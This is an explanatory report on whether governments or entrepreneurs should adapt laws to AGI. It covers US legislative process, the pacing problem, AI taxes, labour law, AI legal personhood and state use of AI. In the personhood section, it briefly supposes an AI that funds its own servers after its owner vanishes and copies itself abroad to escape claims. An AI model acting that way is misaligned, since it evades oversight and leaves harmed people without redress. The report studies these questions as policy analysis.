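# Adapting Legislation to Artificial General Intelligence: The Case for Government and the Case for Entrepreneurs

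## How laws are made and why they trail new technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Lawmakers wrote almost all existing law on the assumption that only people could do such tasks. Revising that law usually takes years, while the abilities of AI systems change within months, and people disagree about who should deal with the mismatch. Some look to governments because they can compel compliance. Others look to entrepreneurs because they know the technology best and can act on that knowledge within days. In this debate, "entrepreneurs" includes both start-up founders and the very large companies that build AI.

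### What counts as AGI

Researchers define AGI in several ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and tests for it in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting text) were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence usually means ability beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, so a system could be AGI without being superintelligent.

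In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% when it could carry its reasoning over from one step to the next, but the benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Engineers can work without an agreed definition, but a statute that applied to "AGI" would need a test that a court could use.

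American official usage adds a further confusion, because a system that federal documents call "Super Intelligence" need not be superintelligent, or even general. At the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order takes its definition from the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set objectives, which would probably include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

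### From a harm to an enforced rule

Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, start making ruinous purchases with their users' money. In the United States, home to several of the leading frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), a federal rule against this would have to go through a long process before it took effect.

Someone first has to establish what is going wrong, and a hundred complaints are not enough to show whether the fault lies in one product, in careless users or in the technology generally. Regulators often deliberately wait at this stage. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, a survey for actuaries, gives their reasons: the technology may not catch on, an early rule may stifle something useful, and risks become measurable only once many people use a product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), however,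 describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI in *International AI Safety Report*, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave society exposed to serious harm.

The problem then has to get onto Congress's agenda. Any member can introduce a bill, but each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair chooses which ones get formal attention (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). The chosen bills may go through hearings, where agencies, companies and citizens' groups point out weaknesses, and then a session in which committee members amend the text. This process puts bills before the members who know the subject best, but a sound bill can fail because the chair prefers another topic.

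Passing a bill depends mainly on getting enough agreement. A simple majority can move a bill through the House of Representatives fairly quickly. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so a contested bill usually needs three-fifths of the senators, normally 60, to reach a final vote. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and if the president vetoes it, only a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. A bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends has to start again. These requirements protect people from laws that a brief or narrow majority would impose on them, and because repeal must go through the same process, people can plan around the laws that do pass. The requirements also let a minority stop a bill for reasons unrelated to the technology.

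A signed law may still leave much undecided, because Congress often sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency that has specialists. For the spending agents, the statute might require "reasonable safeguards", leaving the agency to decide whether that means a spending cap, a confirmation step or something else. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure. The agency publishes a proposed rule, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, reviews the comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and replies to the comments. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, and the most expensive ones need an analysis showing that their benefits justify their costs. Public comment and presidential review help catch mistakes, and they also supply some of the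 consent that an election would, since the officials who write rules are not elected.

A final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, which gives the people it binds time to comply. The fixed waiting periods therefore total only about two months. When a rule takes years, most of the time goes into drafting, analysis, review and answering comments.

An agency must follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as to make one, so each update takes nearly as much effort as the original. This is the procedure's most awkward feature for a fast-moving technology. However, an agency may issue non-binding guidance without inviting comments, and it may go straight to a final rule where the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

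After an agency issues a rule, people harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Judicial review keeps unelected officials within the limits Congress set, but it also gives them a reason to spend more time preparing to defend each rule in court. Critics allege that procedural burdens have made agencies slow, or unwilling, to write and update rules, a problem they call ossification. A judge can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can overturn a new rule by a fast-track vote or deny the agency money to enforce it.

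If the rule survives, investigators still have to find the companies that break it.

### Speed and force

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which courts can enforce, from soft law, meaning standards, codes and pledges that courts cannot enforce directly. The main instruments differ in how quickly they can be adopted and in what they can do once adopted.

| Instrument | Speed | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Slow: needs both chambers and usually the president | Binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down |
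| Agency rule | Slow: needs notice, comment and often White House review | Binds like a statute, within the powers that Congress granted |
| Executive order | Fast: needs one signature | Directs executive agencies; a later president can revoke it |
| Court ruling | Unpredictable: needs a dispute, then appeals | Binds the parties and, as precedent, guides later cases |
| Soft law | Fast: needs only a willing author | Binds nobody directly; works through reputation, customers and insurers |

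The "Super Intelligence" order shows how quickly an executive order can take effect and how limited its reach is. Federal agencies had to change their terminology at once, and they mostly did, though Giella found both terms on the State and Energy Departments' websites. The order could not bind the states or Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same.

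Soft law can sometimes be enforced indirectly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of stem cell research. Scientists need to publish, and the top journals refuse papers from those who cannot show that they followed the agreed standards. A court can also hold a company liable for ignoring a principle that the rest of its industry accepts. But when Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Governments had set up more of these programmes than industry or any other kind of body had.

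### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws that govern it. The idea predates the term. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn wrote of "cultural lag", the delay between a change in one part of society and the adjustment it forces in another. The textbook chapter *Sources of Social Change* recounts one of his examples. Factories made work far more dangerous after the American Civil War, but injured workers could not get adequate compensation because negligence law let them sue only the individual at fault, typically a fellow worker.

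Germany had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884 that Americans could have copied, so Ogburn saw that ignorance did not explain this delay. Some of his explanations were procedural, such as the fact that most state legislatures then met only every two years. Others were political. One group felt the need for the reform, but the whole society had to enact it, and wealthier people who expected to pay for it had reason to resist.

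The author Larry Downes later turned the idea into a "law of disruption". The blog post *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) approvingly quotes the version in his 2009 book: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." This is a good slogan, but it doesn't specify how to measure either rate of change. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, made the claim more specific by adding that the law may be slowing down while technology accelerates, with legislation often in gridlock, regulation frequently ossified, and court cases moving slowly.

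Lag is hard to measure, as Ogburn admitted. Law never fits its circumstances perfectly, so it is seldom clear when it stopped fitting, and a proposal that fails to pass may have been a bad one. Some delay is also deliberate, as when regulators wait for evidence. The pacing problem is only the part of the delay that does more harm than the checking and consent do good, and people who agree on every date can still disagree about how large that part is.

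Faster lawmaking alone would not solve everything. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, observed that a technology is easiest to steer early, when its effects are unknown, and hardest to steer once they are known. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. When the ride-hailing company Uber had few drivers, a city could have stopped it easily, but nobody knew how it would affect traffic, taxi drivers or passengers. By the time the effects were visible, many users wanted to keep it. Margan calls this "too big to ban". Even a city council able to legislate overnight would not have known what to write when Uber was small. Collingridge recommended proceeding by trial and error, in small steps and with designs that people could still change.

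### Three kinds of lag

"The law has not kept up" can describe quite different failures.

Some new technologies have no law written specifically for them. Marchant noted in 2021 that the United States still had no such law for nanotechnology, although some experts had insisted 15 years earlier that only hard law could govern it. These gaps are rarely total, because general laws on product safety or fraud also apply to new products.

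In other cases a rule exists but no longer fits, as with the negligence law that failed factory workers. In a modern example, Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) observes that privacy regulations often describe a version of a technology that is already out of date. An outdated rule can also be too strict, forbidding something that has become safe.

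A rule may also be adequate but unenforced. In *AI v. the Law*, Ryan Long includes in the pacing problem the limited capacity of enforcement bodies, which now face fakes and spam from senders who are hard to identify. Faster legislation would do little to help these bodies, which need more staff, money and technical skill. Lawmakers are needed when a rule is missing, and when one is outdated, someone must be willing to renegotiate the compromise behind it.

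### What entrepreneurs can do

Entrepreneurs have three roles in this process, and arguments about "leaving it to entrepreneurs" often shift between them. First, they can govern their own products by testing them, limiting their uses and publishing safety policies. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such policies for their most advanced AI in 2025, and that most AI risk management remains voluntary.

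Entrepreneurs can also change the law by acting first. An evasive entrepreneur works around or defies existing rules, which creates pressure to change them. Scholars use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" when changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, as it was for Uber.

Companies' third role is to influence lawmakers directly, through lobbying, testimony at hearings and comments on proposed rules. Agencies need the information companies have, but this influence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. A company can play all three roles at once, and success in one doesn't show that it behaves well in another. For example, a firm may test its products scrupulously and still lobby for a law that shuts out its rivals.

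People hold four competing positions on how to divide the work between governments and entrepreneurs. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts, such as how slow governments are and whether companies restrain themselves.

- Supporters of permissionless innovation would allow new products by default and deal with harms as they appear, mostly under existing law.
- Supporters of binding rules want government to set enforceable duties for frontier developers before serious harm occurs.
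- Supporters of radical optionality would build the state's knowledge, staff and legal powers now, while holding back from heavy regulation.
- Supporters of shared regulation would let firms test products under relaxed rules in supervised trials, called regulatory sandboxes, or would have government set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to secure them.

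## Which laws AGI would put under strain

Most arguments about AI legislation concern rules aimed at AI, such as who pays when a product causes harm and which safety tests a frontier developer must run. AGI would also strain laws that don't mention AI but depend on people doing most of the work. A payroll tax raises money because employers need staff. Courts can hear nearly everyone who sues because the weeks of tedious effort involved deter many people from suing. If AI could do that work, these laws would have different effects without any change in their wording.

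### Taxes and income support

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes, which are a percentage of wages, make up about 36% of the total. Individual income taxes make up another 49%, and about a fifth of that comes from business and investment income.

A hypothetical country pays for pensions and health care with a 15% payroll tax. AI then makes the country richer while wages fall as a share of income.

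| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wages as a share of income | 60% | 40% |
| Total wages | 600 | 480 |
| Payroll tax revenue | 90 | 72 |
| Cost of benefits | 90 | 90 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 18 |

Income has risen by 20% and the scheme's revenue has fallen by 20%, even before anyone claims extra benefits. Raising the payroll tax to 18.75% would close the gap, but it would also make workers more expensive compared with AI. An employer who replaces a worker with AI already saves the payroll tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that programmes for workers lose this money just when more workers may need them. A 2.5% tax on the 720 of income that does not come from wages would also close the gap, so the country can afford its pensions, but its legislature has to change what it taxes.

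If wages fell far enough, payroll taxes could not raise enough revenue at any rate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the maximum revenue from labour taxes as a share of GDP: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital takes 90%.

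Economists and companies disagree about what to tax instead. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, include shifting taxes towards capital and the gains from AI. The top American tax rate is currently 37% on labour income but 20% on capital gains, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026).

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, because a tax on robots or computing hardware discourages firms from building them, whereas a tax on a household's chatbot subscription does not. They would exempt business purchases, since a tax at every stage of production accumulates in the final price. Their advice changes if AGI systems start to run firms by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Such firms would pay little in wages, report little taxable profit and sell little to households, so governments might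 have to tax their accumulation of resources directly. (Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but the company had no input into the analysis.)

A tax meant to slow job losses would have to fall on the business uses that Korinek and Lockwood exempt. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the tax rate would depend on the official unemployment rate and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as childcare and housing construction. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also argues that taxing companies' use of AI has merit, since even a small charge would make them think harder about replacing people. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026),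 a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. The right tax therefore depends on whether its purpose is to raise money or to slow the replacement of workers. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have been choosing taxes before deciding what they are for.

Tokens are also awkward to tax. One expert in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say what counts as one token. Developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce their tax by using fewer, larger ones. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists two such proposals: a 10% surcharge on token charges from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo,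 and a 3% levy on model revenue from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public ownership would avoid the need to measure AI use. A New York Times column excerpted on TaxProf Blog describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of the leading AI companies.

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that any of this is necessary. He told Bloomberg Government that he did not expect AI to displace workers too quickly for governments to handle, and that they could go on taxing income and consumption as before. He is right that income would remain taxable, but a payroll tax applies only to wages, and Congress would have to replace any revenue lost if wages fell.

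Income support has a timing problem as well as a funding problem. Since 1970, a US programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) says that these extensions can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones. It suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. This would be a trigger clause, a provision that takes effect when a stated condition is met. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

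A trigger clause lets Congress do the slow work of legislating in advance, but it helps only if the right condition activates it. In the imaginary country above, wages could have fallen by a fifth without anyone losing a job, and a trigger tied to unemployment would not have activated. Anthropic recognises this danger and recommends tracking wages and labour's share of income too. Payment systems also have to work quickly. During the pandemic, many American states ran their unemployment schemes on old computer systems and took months to deliver emergency extensions.

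Only a legislature can impose a tax or create a right to benefits. Companies could make binding promises to share exceptional profits, an idea Korinek and Lockwood mention as a complement to taxation. But a pension scheme needs revenue that does not depend on a company's consent. The bills now before Congress will lapse unless they pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Labour law

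Labour law protects people mainly through their jobs. Employers must pay a minimum wage, give notice of large layoffs and bargain with recognised unions, and many Americans get their health insurance through work. These protections do little for someone a company never hired. Anthropic cites evidence that employment has already grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. AGI could also weaken unions, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can have AI do the strikers' work.

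OpenAI proposes portable benefits, so that health care, pensions and training follow workers from job to job. It would also give workers a formal say in how employers use AI, and turn some productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours. Anthropic suggests multi-year tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It warns that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they would tie people's income more tightly to employment.

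AGI would also strain occupational licensing laws, which reserve certain tasks for qualified people. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certification. When no machine could do the reserved tasks, the laws only had to separate qualified people from unqualified ones. With AGI, they would also determine whether a machine could practise medicine or law. Anthropic proposes that the federal government pay states to make it easier for people to enter licensed occupations, without weakening the rules on what licensed workers may do. That might help a displaced accountant retrain as a nurse, but state legislatures and licensing boards would still have to decide whether AGI could legally do the nurse's work.

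A company can retrain its staff, consult them about AI or shorten their hours without a new law, but it is less likely to do so if rivals can undercut it by replacing their workers. Anthropic says "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". If disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, with unemployment at around 10%, Anthropic would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement across all firms. This argument is convenient for a company that sells AI, since it excuses the company from slowing down on its own, but it is still a good argument for legislation wherever protecting workers costs a firm more than it gains.

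### Whether an AI agent can own, contract or sue

Existing law generally treats an AI agent as a tool. When an agent buys something, the person or company using it is the buyer. The agent owns nothing and cannot sue or be sued.

This arrangement becomes awkward as agents take on longer tasks. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that do much of a start-up's work, one of which buys market data that the supplier never delivers. The agent might need to demand a refund or go to court to finish its task. For now, a human or a company would have to bring the case, which works as long as somebody is responsible for the agent and paying attention.

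Sometimes people harmed by an AI will have nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has disappeared. Maritime law offers a precedent, because a court can seize a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. But a ship in harbour is hard to hide and valuable enough to sell, while an AI agent might copy itself to a server abroad and leave an empty account behind.

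It may also be unclear which agent is responsible, since thousands of copies of one model can run at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The law would treat it as one actor even as the AI systems inside it changed, just as a corporation remains the same when its staff leave. An advantage of this sort of legal fiction, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), is that lawmakers can choose the rights and duties that go with it. For example, they could let an AI entity hold money to pay claims against it without letting it vote.

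*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and would let AI systems own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that a superintelligent AI would then have reasons to respect the legal order, partly because the law would protect AI systems from one another. This reasoning is weakest for the most powerful systems, which would need the law's protection least. Ownership would also make it easier for an AI to accumulate wealth without paying wages or buying consumer goods, the situation that worries Korinek and Lockwood.

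Existing law may already meet some of entrepreneurs' needs. *How to Count AIs* cites a legal argument that software can control an ordinary company through private agreements, and courts can decide case by case whether an agent's purchases bind its user. But a new kind of legal person, such as the A-corp, normally needs a statute, and that statute would have to require it to hold assets or insurance. Otherwise a developer could put its riskiest agents into A-corps with no money and leave victims to sue those.

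### Procedures that depend on effort

Anyone may comment on a proposed regulation, complain to a regulator or file a lawsuit. Few people do, because it takes time and skill, so officials and judges can read what they receive. AGI could write a competent objection to every proposed rule for almost nothing.

AI has made legal documents easier to draft, and courts have begun to see the effects. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford University study of civil suits filed in two Californian counties in 2026, which found signs of AI use in more than a third of the suits, excluding debt collection. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describes people without lawyers bringing suits full of invented citations against mortgage companies. Lawyers also misuse AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn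 That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida appeal judges rebuked a lawyer in September 2026 for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

It is harder to tell how many of these cases exist only because of AI. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by people representing themselves in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 477 the year before, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI. In The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), a judge expects filings to double in 2026, but attributes this to immigration cases as well as AI. AI may also help a tenant who has a sound claim but cannot afford a lawyer go to court, and raising court fees to deter frivolous suits would deter that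 tenant too.

Public comments could cause even more trouble, because an agency must consider them before it issues a rule. An official who reads 40 comments a day would need 50 working days to read 2,000 and about 20 years to read 200,000. An opponent could delay the rule through the backlog alone, without persuading anybody. If the agency skimmed the comments, the opponent could sue it for overlooking a serious objection. AI could help officials with the reading, but somebody would still have to judge whether the objections were right.

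*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) recommends stronger online identity checks and new forms of large-scale public consultation. Bullock, Hammond and Krier admire Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, which favours notes supported by people from different political sides. In a consultation run this way, a thousand copies of one opinion would count for little. Identity checks would expose one person posing as a thousand but could not stop a thousand real people from each submitting a long AI-written comment. The checks could also discourage people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees reporting their own company.

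Courts can punish lawyers for invented citations and change many of their filing rules without legislation. Agencies can group identical comments. But agencies cannot stop considering comments, because Congress requires them to, and courts cannot simply stop hearing lawsuits, because the right to sue has constitutional roots. AI companies could make their products check citations before a user files anything, which would improve the filings but not reduce their number.

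### The state's own use of AGI

A government needs people to carry out its orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign, leak documents or work slowly. Constitutions rarely list such resistance among the limits on state power, because until now no ruler could govern without these people. With AGI, a government could replace many of them with systems that obey whoever controls them.

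Bullock and colleagues point out that human officials bring loyalties and motives to their work, and that nobody knows whether AI would reliably do the same. They also cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy spread because it made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. A government that depended less on its people's labour would have less reason to fear their protests.

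By making laws easier to enforce, AI could change their effect without any change to their text. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers regularly do the same at empty junctions, and police officers usually let them go. If AI watched every street camera, a government could punish every small offence of this kind, even though the laws' drafters had counted on officers to use their discretion. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, since it would expose bad laws and create pressure to repeal them.

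Their larger argument builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are roughly equal in power. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes dissent, while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect rights. Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor in either direction.

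An overbearing state could develop even if nobody planned a dictatorship. AGI would make surveillance cheap, and agencies would hand more decisions to AGI because it was faster, cheaper and often better than their staff. Control would pass from thousands of officials to the few people who set the system's goals. A failing state could develop if companies, criminals and citizens adopted AGI faster than the government did. They could use it to hide money, invent identities and manipulate elections, while billions of AI agents produced more activity than regulators could follow. People might stop obeying or paying taxes to a government that could no longer protect them.

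Bullock and colleagues consider neither outcome inevitable. They expect AGI to improve many public services, and give the example of American tax audits. The tax authority's current software picks out low-income families claiming a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

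The argument is hard to test because it would fit either a stronger or a weaker state. It is useful in practice because it shows how a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Identity checks would help a weak state find fraudsters, but they would also help a despotic one find its critics. Strong encryption would protect those critics but also hide the fraudsters. A legislature would need to limit the use of such powers in the same law that granted them.

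OpenAI calls for clear legal and technical limits on how governments use AI. In an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock proposes requiring a human official to formally approve every high-stakes decision. This would give citizens a person to hold responsible. It would do less to replace the check on power that came from a ruler's need for many people to cooperate, because a ruler who once needed ten thousand officers would need only a few people willing to sign. A stronger rule would reserve some tasks, such as making arrests, for human officers with the right to refuse unlawful orders.

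A company can refuse to sell AI to the police or restrict its use by contract, but the government may find another supplier or build its own system. An executive order is too easy to revoke, so a lasting limit has to come from a legislature or a constitution, and courts must be willing to enforce it against the government in power.

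## The case for letting entrepreneurs lead under existing law

A company that cheats its customers commits fraud whether a salesman or a chatbot tells the lie. People who oppose new AI laws argue from cases like this that general law already covers most of the harm AI could do. They conclude that developers should release products without asking permission, courts should compensate the people those products injure, and legislatures should step in only where that fails.

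The position combines an economic argument that entrepreneurs should go first with a legal argument that the law can safely follow. Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of the economic argument, developed his version at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, has recently made the legal argument at length.

### Permission by default

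Thierer (2020), in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, defends permissionless innovation against the precautionary principle. Under that principle, a start-up must prove that its untried product is safe before selling it, whereas Thierer would make the regulator prove that the product is dangerous.

One reason to prefer Thierer's default is that the harm a ban does is hard to see. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. People blame the agency when it approves a drug that kills patients, but nobody can say exactly who died waiting for a life-saving drug it delayed, so its staff have a reason to be too cautious.

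Thierer leaves more room for regulation than the slogan "permissionless innovation" suggests. In the chapter *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* (2020), he says its advocates rarely want to abolish existing agencies, and he describes several options between a ban and no regulation. For instance, carmakers can release new models that meet safety standards, and the regulator can have unsafe ones recalled. Compulsory labels and public education campaigns are weaker options.

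Thierer's more unusual argument concerns existing bad laws, which legislatures seldom repeal, partly because established businesses defend them. Evasive entrepreneurs, such as Uber's founders, launch their products despite such laws, and once customers rely on a product, officials must either take away something popular or change the law. Thierer compares this to civil disobedience and thinks it can check governments when elections and courts fail to. Tougher enforcement may not stop it, because people who think a rule is silly may evade it more as it tightens, and companies can move to places that treat them better.

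This is a good way to find out whether customers want a product, but a much worse way to find out whether the rule was protecting somebody else. If a cheap AI agent saved its users money by flooding other people's businesses with fake bookings, it might be very popular, and officials would face just as much pressure to leave it alone. Thierer accepts that evasion has downsides, but officials can't tell from popularity alone whether a rule is outdated or merely inconvenient to the people breaking it.

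Thierer relies heavily on soft law for questions of safety and ethics. Typically, officials bring companies, engineers and campaigners together to agree on good practice, which they can revise as the technology changes. Such groups have produced advice on drones, facial recognition and driverless cars. They often advise encrypting personal data, using it only for a stated purpose and deleting it after a set time. Thierer expects this advice to work alongside enforceable law. A company that promises to delete data but secretly keeps it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can punish such deception.

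Public disapproval can also work quickly. In 2013 Google launched Glass, glasses with a built-in display. Privacy campaigners hated it, people called its wearers "Glassholes", and within two years Google had stopped selling it to consumers. Thierer admits that the $1,500 price may also have contributed.

But informal pressure isn't always gentler than legislation. After Senate hearings in 1954 on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, American publishers adopted a code that banned nudity and explicit violence, without Congress having to pass a law. Dickinson calls this an overreaction that stifled comics for decades. Soft law also depends on the people who run it. Thierer's examples from AI included OpenAI, which he described as a nonprofit research organisation but which now competes to sell AI to the public.

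### What lawmakers cannot know

Thierer's default is more attractive if even a careful legislature can't work out the right rules in advance. The main argument that it can't comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who developed it in 1937 and 1945 and used it against central planning. Dickinson applies this "knowledge problem" to AI. Suppose Congress wanted to cap what an AI agent may spend without asking its user, to prevent ruinous purchases.

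1. Congress would need technical knowledge, such as how often agents make mistakes and whether users notice them. Experts could supply much of this.
2. It would also need to know people's circumstances. A pensioner may want to approve anything over $20. A restaurant owner may want her agent to buy $3,000 of fish at five in the morning without waking her.
3. Knowledge of this second kind is scattered among millions of people, and they couldn't write most of it down. Some of it doesn't exist until a person has to choose. Dickinson says that he didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house and had to decide.
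4. No survey or database can therefore collect it all, however good the computers are. Congress has to guess.
5. A statute makes the guess compulsory. Companies can't try other limits, so it becomes harder to find out that the guess was wrong.

In a market, nobody has to gather this knowledge in one place. Companies try different limits, users pick the ones that suit them, and companies that chose badly lose business.

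Fast-changing technologies make the problem worse. What officials learn goes out of date while they write the rule, and people haven't yet settled on how to use the product. The best-informed people tend to work for the companies, so officials who rely on them risk regulatory capture. Dickinson points out that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question. He doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI.

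In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that this has already happened with AI. Bills in California and New York treated the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it was. The legislators wanted to catch only the largest models, but ordinary ones soon exceed any fixed threshold.

Hayek's argument works best against detailed rules for products whose users bear the risks. The restaurant owner's choice shows what she wants from her agent, but not what a stranger would want if it cheated him, and the stranger isn't a customer who can put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy. Some rules also need very little local knowledge. For example, Congress could require developers to report the theft of a dangerous model without knowing what their customers prefer.

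The contrast between planners and markets is also less sharp than it was in Hayek's day. A company that sets an AI system's default behaviour for hundreds of millions of people has to guess at their circumstances, as a planner does, although it has the advantage of being able to change its guess within a week.

### The internet in the 1990s

Defenders of this position point to the American internet as proof that this approach works. In its July 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration said governments should "encourage industry self-regulation" and avoid undue restrictions. Responsibility for the internet moved from the National Science Foundation, which funds research, to a Commerce Department agency and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. Between 2000 and 2010, six expert groups studied children's safety online. According to Thierer, they generally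 preferred education to regulation, mainly because the technology was changing so fast.

Even some of Thierer's critics accept this example. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should prepare now to regulate AI, but agrees that the hands-off policy has aged well. It contrasts that policy with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to get ahead of home taping, but personal computers almost immediately made the law mostly obsolete. (Charlie Bullock is a different person from the Bullock who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.)

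In the 1990s the United States limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. Freethink's *Governing AGI* says that software companies didn't want to maintain separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the weak standard spread everywhere, including the United States.

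However, American internet policy in the 1990s also included the export limit, so the government was less hands-off than the success story implies. Congress also helped internet companies with a special law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dickinson dislikes Section 230 because offline businesses get no such protection for the same conduct.

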